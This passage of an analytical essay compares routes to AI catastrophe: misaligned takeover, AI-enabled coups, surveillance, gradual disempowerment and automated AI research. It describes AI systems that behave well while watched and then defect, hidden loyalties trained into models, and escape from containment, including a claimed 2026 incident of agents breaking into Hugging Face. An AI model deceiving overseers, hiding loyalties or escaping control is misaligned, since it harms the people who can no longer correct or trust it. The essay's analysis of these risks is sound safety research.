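- **Less time to adapt.** Defences often depend on physical work that AI cannot speed up much. AI might help design a virus and a vaccine equally quickly, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to make, distribute and administer the vaccine.
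- **Lost oversight.** As people do less of the research, they have fewer chances to notice problems and lose the expertise to fix them. A misaligned system could then corrupt the training of its successors or escape containment, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into the AI company Hugging Face in 2026.
- **Eroded checks on power.** Rival states, companies and branches of government can restrain each other only while none of them can vastly outthink the rest. A state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, or a small group with secret access to advanced AI might manipulate key officials.

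Chan and colleagues add qualifications that the book's central claim lacks. AI might surpass people at mathematics or hacking long before it surpasses them at everything, which would leave more time to respond. Even AI that was superhuman at everything might have to wait for experiments, specialised materials and regulators. It could also speed up safety research.

Of the three effects, only lost oversight leads directly to takeover. Less time to adapt would worsen biological attacks and job losses, while weaker checks would help people seize power. Rapid takeoff thus increases all these dangers, and speed alone does not make takeover the largest. *AI 2040: Plan A*, from the same team as *AI 2027*, also links speed to several dangers. It proposes a verified deal between the United States and China to slow AI development. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the team argues that this would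 reduce mass job loss and the concentration of power as well as the risk of losing control.

### How strong is the chain?

A long chain of events can be unlikely even if each step seems plausible. If each of five steps had an 80% chance of happening once the earlier steps had happened, the chance of all five would be about 33% (0.8^5).

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, sets out six conditions for a catastrophe that unfolds within a couple of weeks:

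1. A superintelligent system exists.
2. It already has the knowledge it needs, or it lacks some of it.
3. If it lacks knowledge, it acquires the rest quickly.
4. It quickly turns that knowledge into control over something that can cause a catastrophe.
5. Its knowledge and control together are enough to cause the catastrophe.
6. It soon uses them to do so.

Luuk, who works in research at Pfizer, mainly disputes the speed of the third and fourth steps. Greater intelligence helps a researcher choose better experiments, but the experiments still take time. Access controls can also keep a system from using its knowledge.

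He tested this with simulated agents that try one idea at a time. An agent with intelligence β picks the best idea with probability β and otherwise picks at random. If a share p of the ideas is productive, the agent's chance of picking a productive one is β + (1 − β)p. When productive ideas are very rare, an agent with β = 0.9 can be at most nine times as fast as one with β = 0.1. Each test took 100 times as long in the physical setting as in the digital one, and even a perfect agent needed 902 units of time to finish, compared with 9.4 in the digital setting. Requiring authorisation for some steps in the digital setting cut the smarter agent's advantage from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold.

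The limit of nine depends on the values Luuk chose, so it is not an estimate of how fast a real superintelligence would be. His agents also cannot design quicker experiments, though a superintelligence might be able to. But some knowledge comes only from waiting to see what happens, so a catastrophe within weeks is much less plausible if it requires new physical technology.

In *AI 2027*, more than two years pass between the arrival of Agent-5 and the biological attack, and during that time people build the factories and grant the permissions the AI needs. Slow experiments would delay this takeover, but the delay would help only if people used it to discover the AI's deception. The weakest steps in the scenario therefore seem to be the human decisions. Leaders see warnings about Agent-4 and continue anyway, then keep giving its successors more authority without finding out that they are being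 deceived. If two committee members had voted differently, the story would have followed its other ending.

Defenders of the argument can reply that this chain is only one of several routes to takeover. Luuk describes three: a system might get past the safeguards on an existing weapon, gain control entirely through computer networks, or invent new physical technology. Slow experiments block only a quick version of the route through new technology. If each route independently had a one-in-three chance of success, at least one would succeed about 70% of the time (1 − (2/3)^3 ≈ 0.70).

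But all of these routes require an AI system that acts against people's wishes. Reliably solving alignment would therefore close every route to autonomous takeover, while blocking one route without solving alignment would leave the others open. This means the case for ranking takeover first depends more on whether developers solve alignment than on how exactly an AI would take over. Tests of present systems can only partly answer that question, because a deceptive system that was waiting to act could behave just like an aligned one while developers were watching.

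## The case that the main danger is people using AI to gain power

Rulers have always depended on other people to carry out their orders. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can stall and workers can strike. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, soldiers broke into the parliament building but refrained from using much violence, and within three hours of the declaration legislators had voted 190 to 0 to demand that he lift martial law. The Constitutional Court, which later removed him from office, gave the soldiers' reluctance as one reason the vote could take place.

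AI systems that obeyed every order would remove this check. Solving alignment would not restore it, because a person who controlled AI that worked exactly as designed could still use it to seize power, and there have always been people who want power. This is the main reason for ranking this danger above takeover by AI.

### Three routes to a coup

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe three ways in which AI could help a small group seize control of a state.

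The simplest case is an AI workforce loyal to one leader. Suppose a president replaces tax inspectors, prosecutors and military planners with AI systems that take instructions from his office. Each replacement might be legal and save money. But the replacements would also remove any inspector who would have refused to harass an opposition newspaper. Chan and colleagues warn that automating important state functions could reduce the human cooperation a leader needs to take or keep power. The president would still need soldiers, or robots and autonomous weapons, to use force against a crowd.

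AI systems could also have hidden loyalties. Someone with enough control over a model's training might make it secretly serve them while it behaved normally for its users and in tests. Ministries and armies that adopted the model would think they controlled it until it acted on its hidden loyalty. Because developers use AI to help build new models, the model might also pass this loyalty on to its successors. This route to power is more speculative than the others, since the loyalty would have to survive retraining and inspection by several organisations.

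The remaining route is exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. Plotters usually have to recruit helpers, any of whom might talk. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI does research as well as human experts, at running costs like today's, one leading developer's computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. A few executives or officials could then have the equivalent of an enormous staff without recruiting people who might warn the public.

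The value of exclusive access depends on how fast AI is improving. Kapoor and Narayanan, in their reply to Thompson published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. At today's pace, that lead is a modest advantage. But in *AI 2027* a company makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, so a three-month lead would equal about 13 years of ordinary progress. A rapid takeoff would make exclusive access a much more dangerous route to power, while the other two routes could work without a rapid takeoff.

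Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check for hidden loyalties, and share access to the most capable systems among several institutions. An AI system that refused illegal orders could obstruct a coup, as soldiers can by refusing to take part. However, somebody would have to decide which orders it refuses, and a leader who controlled the system could try to change that decision.

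A human coup might also lead to an AI takeover. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-Enabled Coups* argued that people who seized power with AI would have to trust it with that power and could not easily use other people to supervise it. If the AI were misaligned, it could keep the power for itself. On this view, preventing human coups would also reduce some of the risk of AI takeover.

### The intelligence curse

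Even a leader who never stages a coup might stop caring what most people want. Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people's work produces taxes and profits, and because people can threaten a ruler's hold on power by voting or rebelling. If AI could do all the work more cheaply, the first reason would disappear. A government that no longer taxed workers, for example, would have less reason to pay for schools, even if parents still wanted human teachers.

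Drago and Laine compare this with the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies. A government that lives on oil needs enough workers and roads to get the oil to a port. It gains little revenue from educating everyone else.

But countries with similar wealth can treat their people very differently. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109.

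Eibl and Hertog think how much rulers spend on welfare depends on the threats they see to their own survival. If so, Drago and Laine's second reason can protect people even where the first is weak. AI could weaken both, since a ruler with loyal AI forces and good surveillance would have less to fear from the public. The intelligence curse would therefore be worst in a country that had also automated its police and army.

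Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If governments came to depend on AI companies as heavily as these two countries depend on oil, the "intelligence curse" would be starting.

Norway also shows that dependence on one source of revenue does not have to end badly. Its oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for each resident. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil but that fairly strong democracies did not. This is encouraging for established democracies, but Drago and Laine expect AI and robots to replace the soldiers and officials who run states, which oil never did.

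Drago and Laine's argument depends on nearly complete automation. As long as AI makes some human work more valuable, people will earn wages that governments want to tax. Voters could also demand a share of AI profits, although Drago and Laine fear that a country which taxed AI heavily to support its citizens would fall behind its rivals. They accept that regulation, sceptical managers and unions could slow automation. A delay would give voters more time to secure a share of the profits while their work still mattered.

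### Reading everyone's conversations

Mass surveillance requires less additional progress in AI than any other way of gaining power, because language models can already read and summarise conversations. In 1989, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had more than 170,000 informers and about 91,000 full-time employees, or one employee for every 176 of the country's 16 million people.

People speak about 16,000 words a day, which is roughly 21,000 tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model processes. In 2025, developers sold their cheapest models for about 10 cents per million tokens of input. At that price, the cost of having a model read everything that 16 million people said would be:

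- 16 million people × 21,000 tokens = 336 billion tokens a day
- 336,000 million tokens × $0.10 per million = $33,600 a day
- $33,600 × 365 = about $12.3 million a year

That is about $135 a year for each full-time Stasi employee. A model 50 times as expensive would cost about $613 million a year, or $38 per resident, which many governments could afford. These figures exclude the cost of the model's written reports, which would be small if it reported only on suspicious conversations.

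It also leaves out the cost of recording what people say. The Stasi needed informers partly because people talked in kitchens and workplaces where it had no microphones. People now have many of their conversations by text, though encryption protects a large share of them. Governments can get other kinds of information more easily. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, pointed out in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the American government can legally buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. He warned that AI can combine these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a massive scale.

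Police would also have to deal with false alarms. If one person in 10,000 was planning a protest, there would be 1,600 planners among 16 million people. A model that found all of them but wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would produce about 160,000 false alarms. Its results would be useless to a court that required proof of guilt. A government that wanted to frighten people might not mind the errors, but it would still need officers to question or arrest the people flagged.

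The best evidence that AI surveillance helps governments keep control comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, 2023) compared almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with about 9,000 episodes of unrest. Police bought more facial recognition technology in the months after local unrest. To test whether the technology worked, the researchers used variation in the weather, which affects how likely people are to gather. Weather that favoured protest led to less unrest in places where the police had already bought more of the technology. The companies that won these contracts also released about 49% more software products in the following two years, so government demand for surveillance seems to have helped the industry develop.

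Using weather makes this stronger evidence than simply comparing places with more and fewer cameras. But the researchers counted unrest that appeared in news reports, so they could have missed people who found less visible ways to protest. China also had a powerful police force before it had facial recognition, so it is a poor guide to what the same cameras would do in a democracy with independent courts.

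The study is also evidence of how fast adoption can be. Chinese police bought new technology within months of a protest because they wanted it and could use it without changing much else, whereas factories took decades to reorganize around electricity. In later work, the same four economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import surveillance AI from China, especially in years of unrest at home.

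### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026, Anthropic and the American military fought over whether an AI company can refuse to let a government use its models in certain ways. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy that ordered his department, which the administration calls the Department of War, to become an "AI-first" fighting force. The strategy required officials to write "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services within 180 days and called for models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications (Department of War, 2026). According to Defense One (2026), the "blockers" it aimed to remove included responsible AI and ethical considerations.

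Anthropic's model, Claude, was already running on the government's classified networks, where the Department used it for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. In his statement of 26 February, Amodei said the company would keep two exceptions in its contracts, one for mass surveillance of Americans and one for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values and said that where it was legal, the law had not caught up with AI. He thought autonomous weapons might one day be essential for defence but that current AI was too unreliable to control them.

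According to Amodei, the Department threatened to stop using Claude, to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to remove its safeguards. He called the last two threats contradictory because one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential.

Hegseth replied on X the next day, accusing Anthropic of trying to strong-arm the military and demanding "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic’s models for every LAWFUL purpose" (reproduced in Peacock, 2026, *Pete Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk*). Breaking Defense reported that his order barred virtually any company that did business with the Pentagon from working with Anthropic. The formal letter was narrower, covering only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of their contracts with the Department, according to Amodei (2026) in *Where things stand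 with the Department of War*.

Some members of Congress objected at once. A letter to Hegseth on the website of the Office of Senator Markey (2026) called the threats "a chilling abuse of government power". Coons (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate subcommittee that oversees defence spending, described Anthropic's two limits as common sense in *Ranking Member Coons statement on Pentagon–Anthropic dispute*.

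The Department had used two different laws against Anthropic, and the company challenged both. In August, a federal judge in California ruled on the first, finding that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. Anthropic was contesting that decision by mid-November (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*).

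The courts disagreed partly because the laws differ. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court did not think the second law required bad intentions. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The court found it reasonable for the Department to fear that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation.

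Both sides can claim to be defending a check on power. Elected governments are supposed to control their armies, and a private company that could veto lawful operations would have power that nobody voted to give it. Amodei accepted that military decisions belong to the military and said his exceptions covered broad kinds of use, not individual operations. Neither side's statements show that the Department planned mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth asked that the law, rather than a supplier, set the limits, and the two sides disagree about whether the law is enough.

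For anyone worried about coups, the appeals court's reasoning matters more than who wins the case. The court allowed the Department to treat a model's potential to refuse as a security risk. It did not consider an unlawful order, which is the kind Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI systems to refuse. But if governments exclude suppliers whose models might refuse, developers will have a commercial reason to make models that obey.

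### Does slow adoption protect people?

A would-be dictator does not need hospitals, schools or law firms to adopt AI. The adoption he does need varies greatly from one route to another:

| Route to power | Who has to adopt AI | What could slow it |
|---|---|---|
| Mass surveillance | One police force or intelligence agency | Privacy law, encryption and limits on buying data |
| AI workforce loyal to one leader | Ministries, police and the army | Courts, contracting rules, staff resistance and a shortage of robots |
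| Hidden loyalties | Many institutions that trust the same model | Inspection and the use of several suppliers |
| Exclusive access | The developer and a few insiders | Competitors close behind and outside oversight |
| Intelligence curse | Almost the whole economy | All the ordinary barriers to adoption |

Slow adoption across the economy would greatly delay the intelligence curse and might make hidden loyalties less useful. It would do little to prevent surveillance or exclusive access, because these require very few organisations to change.

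Armies can also decide to adopt AI faster than everyone else. Emil Michael, the Department of War's under secretary for research and engineering, said the department had historically used too little AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026). To change this, the January strategy called for giving the armed forces the latest models within 30 days of public release and giving three million civilian and military staff access to leading AI models. A new "Barrier Removal Board" would meet monthly and could waive rules that Congress had not written into law. The strategy stated that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

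A memo cannot guarantee that any of this will happen on time. The Department made its formal determination against Anthropic on 3 March, and its deadline for ending all work with the company was 30 September, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). If the Department allows itself almost seven months to stop using one supplier's software, it will probably take much longer to rebuild its chain of command around AI.

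Many of the things that delay adoption would also obstruct a coup. Contracting rules, safety tests and legal reviews slow an army's purchases of AI. They also give officials a chance to ask what a new system is for and whose orders it follows. The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive laws. A leader who wanted to remove the remaining obstacles would therefore need help from Congress or have to break the law openly, and either would alert people who might stop him.

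But slow adoption protects people only when the cause of the delay can also restrain the leader. If an office still uses paper files because nobody has bought new software, the leader can order the software. A court that can forbid the office to use it offers some protection, but courts are slow. The two rulings on Anthropic came about six months after the designations, whereas South Korea's legislators had to act within hours.

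Obstruction can also make people more willing to let a leader bypass the normal process. In their reply to Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that veto points built up over decades have made it hard for the American government to pass ordinary policy, which makes action by the president alone look attractive. They cite the designation of Anthropic as a worrying example of government control over AI. This complicates the normal technology view, because some of the friction that slows adoption may help weaken democratic government.

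Uneven adoption may be the most dangerous pattern. If a president's office and the police used AI to plan, write and monitor while courts, legislators and journalists worked as they do now, the executive could act faster than anyone could examine its actions. Chan and colleagues note that the spread of AI could help preserve checks on power. For instance, a legislature with good AI could read every government contract and find any that gives a single office command over a police system. Slow adoption by courts, legislatures and the press would then make people less safe, even if it protected their jobs.

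### Companies as rivals to the state

Companies that develop AI start with some advantages over politicians. They can use their newest systems before anyone else, and because they train the models, their leaders are in the best position to build hidden loyalties into them. Drago and Laine also expect these companies to collect fees from almost every other business as AI replaces workers. If this happened, a few companies would have economic power that only states have had before.

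AI companies lack soldiers, police and the authority to make laws. If an executive tried to use a company's AI to seize power, a government could send officers to its offices and cut off the electricity to its data centres. That could change if the officers' communications, the electricity grid and the army's planning all ran on the company's models. Governments that adopt AI slowly keep staff who can do the work without it, which limits how much a supplier can demand.

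The Washington appeals court accepted a mild version of this worry. According to Mondaq's summary, it concluded that Anthropic's training of Claude could constrain military operations even if the company could not alter the model after delivery. The court did not need to find that Anthropic had hidden anything. A government that depends on an AI system trained by others has to trust them, whatever their intentions.

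Using several suppliers would reduce this dependence, because the government could switch if one became a threat. But it could just as easily switch away from a company that refused to help with something wrong. The Pentagon and OpenAI announced a deal within hours of Hegseth's post about Anthropic. A company's refusal can stop a government only if its competitors also refuse or the law protects its right to refuse.

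## The case that people lose influence without anyone seizing it

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose control over the economy, culture and the state through enough ordinary decisions to replace them with AI, even if nobody planned it and no AI system rebelled. A company that replaces its accountants, for example, usually just wants lower costs, unlike a leader who replaces his soldiers with obedient AI systems to gain power.

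### Why institutions serve people

The argument starts with two reasons institutions give people much of what they want. People steer institutions deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and institutions need people's labour and thinking. Kulveit and colleagues think this need may matter more than votes, and that people overlook it because it has existed in every society so far.

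Shops sell coffee because customers can pay for it, and most customers earn the money by working. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output. Workers' pay makes up about 60%, a share that has barely changed in over a century. Culture also depends on people, since a movement that destroyed its followers would usually die out with them. States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers.

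AI could end this dependence. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone still has to decide what to calculate and what the answer means. If AI could do that too, displaced workers would have no better job to move into. AI can also pass on culture. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved like a moody, hostile character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, and the posts became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then make other companies' models act like Sydney. The character did little harm, but it spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

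Competition would reward those who replaced people first. A firm whose managers check every decision may lose business to one that lets AI decide in seconds. Employing people also means following minimum wage and safety rules that do not apply to AI. Countries would face similar pressure from rivals. Students and firms may stop investing in skills for work they expect AI to take over, leaving fewer people able to do it if anyone wanted to reverse course.

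The state may fail to protect people from these pressures, because companies can use their profits to influence laws and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Redistribution also has a drawback, since citizens supported with money from AI companies would depend on a government that no longer needed them.

In the milder outcome, people grow richer but have less and less say in decisions. In the worst one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people cannot afford necessities. A government could prevent this by taxing a small part of an enormous economy to support everyone, but it might no longer have reasons to do so.

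### A government that no longer needs wages

The US federal government illustrates one of those reasons, because most of its revenue today comes from taxes on pay. The Congressional Budget Office's (CBO) *Monthly Budget Review* (2026) reports that the government collected about $3.66 trillion between October 2025 and May 2026. About $2.51 trillion of that, or 69%, was income and payroll taxes withheld from pay. This slightly overstates the contribution of wages because the government later refunds some of the money. Corporate income taxes supplied only 6%.

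If every wage rose by 10% and tax rates stayed the same, federal revenue would rise by almost 7%. If taxes on wages supplied only a tenth of revenue, the same rise would add 1%. The government would then have much less to gain from making people more productive, and this weaker incentive is behind the "intelligence curse".

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) show why higher tax rates could not make up the difference. In their model, owners of capital receive a share α of output and workers receive the rest, so a tax on wages at rate τ raises τ(1 − α) of output. A 30% tax raises 18% of output when capital's share is 40%, but only 3% when capital's share is 90%. With capital's share at 90%, even a 100% tax on wages would raise at most 10% of output.

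Korinek and Lockwood propose shifting taxes to consumption. If AI systems later absorbed most resources, governments could tax AI capital directly, at about 4% a year in a simple version of the model. These taxes could keep a state solvent, but they would not make it depend on people's work again. A consumption tax would give people little leverage if they were spending money the government had given them.

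Federal revenue shows no sign of this shift yet. CBO (2025) reported that individual income taxes rose from 8.4% of US output in 2024 to 8.8% in 2025, above the 50-year average of 8.0%. In *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, Long (2026) considers the worry about the tax base overstated and advises against changing taxes on the assumption that labour income will fall.

Governments also spend heavily on people who no longer work. Social Security and Medicare, which mainly serve older Americans, made up 37% of U.S. federal spending in the ten months to July 2026, based on figures in the Treasury's *Monthly Treasury Statement* (2026). Retired people vote and governments listen to them, which is good evidence that a group can keep its influence without paying much tax on wages. But retired people live in a country that still needs workers, soldiers and officials, many of whom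 are their children. Nobody has seen how elections work in a state that doesn't need people to do those jobs.

### Two other slow catastrophes

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a related decline. In its first part, AI becomes very good at reaching goals that are easy to measure but are poor substitutes for what people want. For example, a police force might use AI to reduce reported crime, and the AI might suppress complaints because that is easier than preventing crime. People correct such failures until the systems become too complex to understand. Because people keep getting richer, they may never all agree that something has gone wrong.

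In the second part, some AI systems seek influence for themselves. They behave well while good behaviour earns them more responsibility, then stop cooperating when a war or cyberattack leaves society unable to recover from a widespread failure of automation. People could also lose control quietly, with generals discovering that their orders have no effect.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes "decisive" catastrophes, such as an abrupt takeover by a superintelligence, from "accumulative" ones, in which smaller harms weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. In her example, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and deepfakes and surveillance have destroyed public trust. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread and regional conflicts grow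 into larger wars.

The accounts differ in what goes wrong, whether AI has to be misaligned and how the story ends:

| Account | Why people lose control | Does AI have to be misaligned? | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | Institutions stop needing people. | No | People's influence fades, with or without a crisis. |
| Christiano's first part | AI pursues measurable goals that drift away from what people want. | Yes | People can no longer steer society. |
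| Christiano's second part | AI systems behave well in order to gain influence. | Yes | Many systems fail or defect together, or quietly stop obeying. |
| Accumulative catastrophe | Many separate harms make society fragile. | No, misuse and careless use can be enough. | A shock brings society down. |

Accumulative collapse and gradual disempowerment call for different remedies, though *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) puts both under the heading of gradual loss of control. Backup power and secure networks might prevent the collapse in Kasirzadeh's example, but they would not stop gradual disempowerment. They could even contribute to it, because nobody would have a reason to bring people back into an automated economy that never broke down. Solving alignment would address most of what Christiano fears, but Kulveit and colleagues expect people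 to lose influence even if every AI system does what its user asks.

Kasirzadeh's claim that the collapse would be permanent is the hardest part of her account to defend, because humanity survived the collapse of earlier civilisations. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread quickly, but it provides little evidence about whether a society could recover from a worse one.

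### Would people let it happen?

In August 2026, Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticised both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group for describing societies that slide towards disaster with hardly any opposition. Both accounts rely on feedback loops, he argues, but only on loops that make matters worse. He thinks they leave out several things that could slow or redirect the process:

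- **Interpretation.** People act on what they believe about AI. Workers who blame AI for layoffs may organise against it even if bad management was the real cause.
- **Collective action.** English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed machines in 1811–12, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI.
- **Differences between countries.** The European Union's protections for workers may soften the loss of jobs, so disempowerment might not be global.
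- **Early choices that are hard to reverse.** Decisions about how companies train and release models could set AI on different paths in different places.

Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point when reactions to the expected arrival of advanced AI become strong enough to redirect AI. A political movement could have this effect years before anyone builds a superintelligence.

Defenders of the gradual scenarios discuss resistance, but they do not work out when it would succeed. Kulveit and colleagues ask why people would not notice and coordinate. They answer that countries which held back would fall behind, and that a state with advanced AI could predict and stop protests. Christiano expects populist movements and even some states that slow down, but he thinks the movements would mostly target the wrong things and the states would fall behind. Kasirzadeh includes protests and riots,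 though mainly as part of the collapse.

The order in which automation happens could decide whether people keep their influence. Governments can use AI to suppress protests only after they have automated much of their policing. If millions of office workers lost their jobs a decade before that, they would face a state that still needed human officers and taxpayers. If governments automated policing first, the same workers would have far less leverage.

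History gives Jedlička only limited support as well. He concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, so his examples show that people are likely to resist, but not that they are likely to win. He also accepts that society could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before a sudden revolt interrupted it.

### Could owners and voters stay in charge?

Suppose AI systems reliably do what their owners ask. Workers might lose their wages, but they could still vote, and their pension funds would still own shares in AI companies. People would then be like shareholders who let managers run a company day to day and can replace them if they do badly.

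Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might live well on dividends and government payments, but doubt that such income would preserve people's influence. They cite Millidge (2025), who points out that England's landed aristocracy entered the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The example shows that wealth may not preserve its owners' power when a new source of wealth grows faster. However, the entrepreneurs were people too, so the example does not show that humanity as a whole could lose power this way.

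Christiano warns that investors may be surrounded by AI advisers that manipulate them into believing they still have an impact. Such manipulation is a serious problem if AI is misaligned, but the warning does not answer an objection that assumes AI is aligned.

Competition better explains how people could lose influence without anyone seizing it. An honest AI system could tell an owner that her company was slipping out of human control. But if she then gave decisions back to people, the company would become slower than its rivals. Each owner might therefore keep delegating to AI even though all of them would prefer to stop. Voters would have the same problem if their country competed with others that had automated more.

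Aligned AI might also help people agree to stop. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest developing AI delegates that faithfully represent people's interests and can keep up with the competition. The objection therefore partly succeeds, because alignment would turn a loss of control into a problem of cooperation, which people sometimes solve. If a few people controlled most of the AI, they might keep their influence while everyone else lost theirs. That would concentrate power even if nobody had deliberately seized it.

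### How speed matters

Slow adoption gives people time to notice what they are losing, but it can also make each step easy to accept. A benefits office might let AI draft its decisions, then decide simple claims, and finally decide every claim while an official signs the letters. Each change would save money, and the staff could easily reverse it at the time. Twenty years later, the office might not employ anyone who had decided a claim without AI. The office would probably have faced far more protest if it had made the whole change in a month.

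Good economic news could also hide the danger. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, based on work by Korinek and Suh, wages rise as AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. A government that waited for wages to fall would miss its best chance to act.

People may also become attached to the systems that replace them. Jedlička describes a study by Nozawa and colleagues (2026) in which children took only days to form strong bonds with robots that could not speak. He expects some people who bond with AI to defend it politically and others to rebel because they feel controlled. A slow transition would give both groups time to grow, so it is hard to say which would prevail.

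Christiano thinks his scenarios would be worse if AI progressed quickly, though he would worry even if people had several years. If takeoff is fast enough, he expects the same basic problems to arise inside an AI laboratory before AI has spread through society. Gradual disempowerment therefore requires AI to spread faster than institutions can adapt, but slowly enough that no person or AI system seizes control first.

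### Gradual does not mean limited

Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires AI to become better or cheaper than people at almost everything, though they say it doesn't require a sudden leap in capability. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that change may be slow, but they expect people to keep outperforming AI in many jobs for decades. If they are right, employers will still pay wages, governments will still tax those wages, and officials will still be able to refuse orders.

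Some of the losses, including those from surveillance, require much less automation. AI can also shape what people read and believe without replacing most workers. People could therefore lose some of their influence even if the normal technology view is right. But they would have a much better chance of winning it back, because the state would still need their taxes and work.

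## Is AI speeding up its own development?

How long people have to respond to any of these dangers depends partly on whether AI speeds up its own development. AI systems already do much of that work. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the share of the company's approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of the company's research and development that AI did with only broad human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August.

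These figures show how much work AI does, not how much faster the models improve. A company could hand most of its coding to AI and still take just as long to find its next good idea. The figures also don't show whether progress would keep accelerating once AI did all the research.

### When automated research accelerates

Economists who study innovation often use an equation that Chan and colleagues apply to AI software:

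dA/dt = θ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of the software, roughly how much developers can get out of a given amount of computing power. L is research labour and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the speed of progress, perhaps because some duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder new discoveries become as the software improves.

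Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, θ L^λ A^(−β). If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate halves every time the software doubles in quality. A company has to keep adding researchers to maintain the same growth rate.

Full automation would change this because better software would add researchers. The same chips could run more AI systems, or more capable ones, so L would grow in proportion to A. The growth rate would then vary as A^(λ−β). It would rise as the software improves only if λ is greater than β, which means the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, are above 1.

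Small differences in r have large effects. The table uses β = 1 and an assumed first doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to double training efficiency.

| r | Growth rate after software improves tenfold | Time for nine doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 times the starting rate | 6.3 years |
| 1.0 | Unchanged | 3.4 years |
| 1.2 | 1.6 times the starting rate | 2.1 years |
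| 1.9 | 8 times the starting rate | 10 months |

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used historical data from three areas of AI research to estimate r, and their central values ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. Averaging across the three areas, Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would become ten times faster than today's within about a year and a half of full automation. This would require r to stay at that level while software improved several hundredfold, with no other bottleneck slowing progress.

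The estimates are too uncertain to show that r is above 1. Their 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and the first two include values below 1, at which progress would fade. The data also come from years when computing power was growing very fast, so some of the progress that Ho and Whitfill credit to researchers may have come from the extra chips. That would make their estimates too high. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, which would make those estimates too low.

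A low r would not rule out a burst of progress. It describes what happens after full automation, but automation could also multiply research labour at the start. Suppose labour rose tenfold at once, with λ at 0.8 and β at 1. The growth rate would jump to 6.3 times its old level (10^0.8), then fall to about four times the old level once software had improved tenfold. Progress would be slowing down but still much faster than anything institutions had dealt with before.

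### What could hold it back

Chan and colleagues list four sources of friction. Diminishing returns are already part of r, but the equation leaves out the other three: shortages of computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take a long time.

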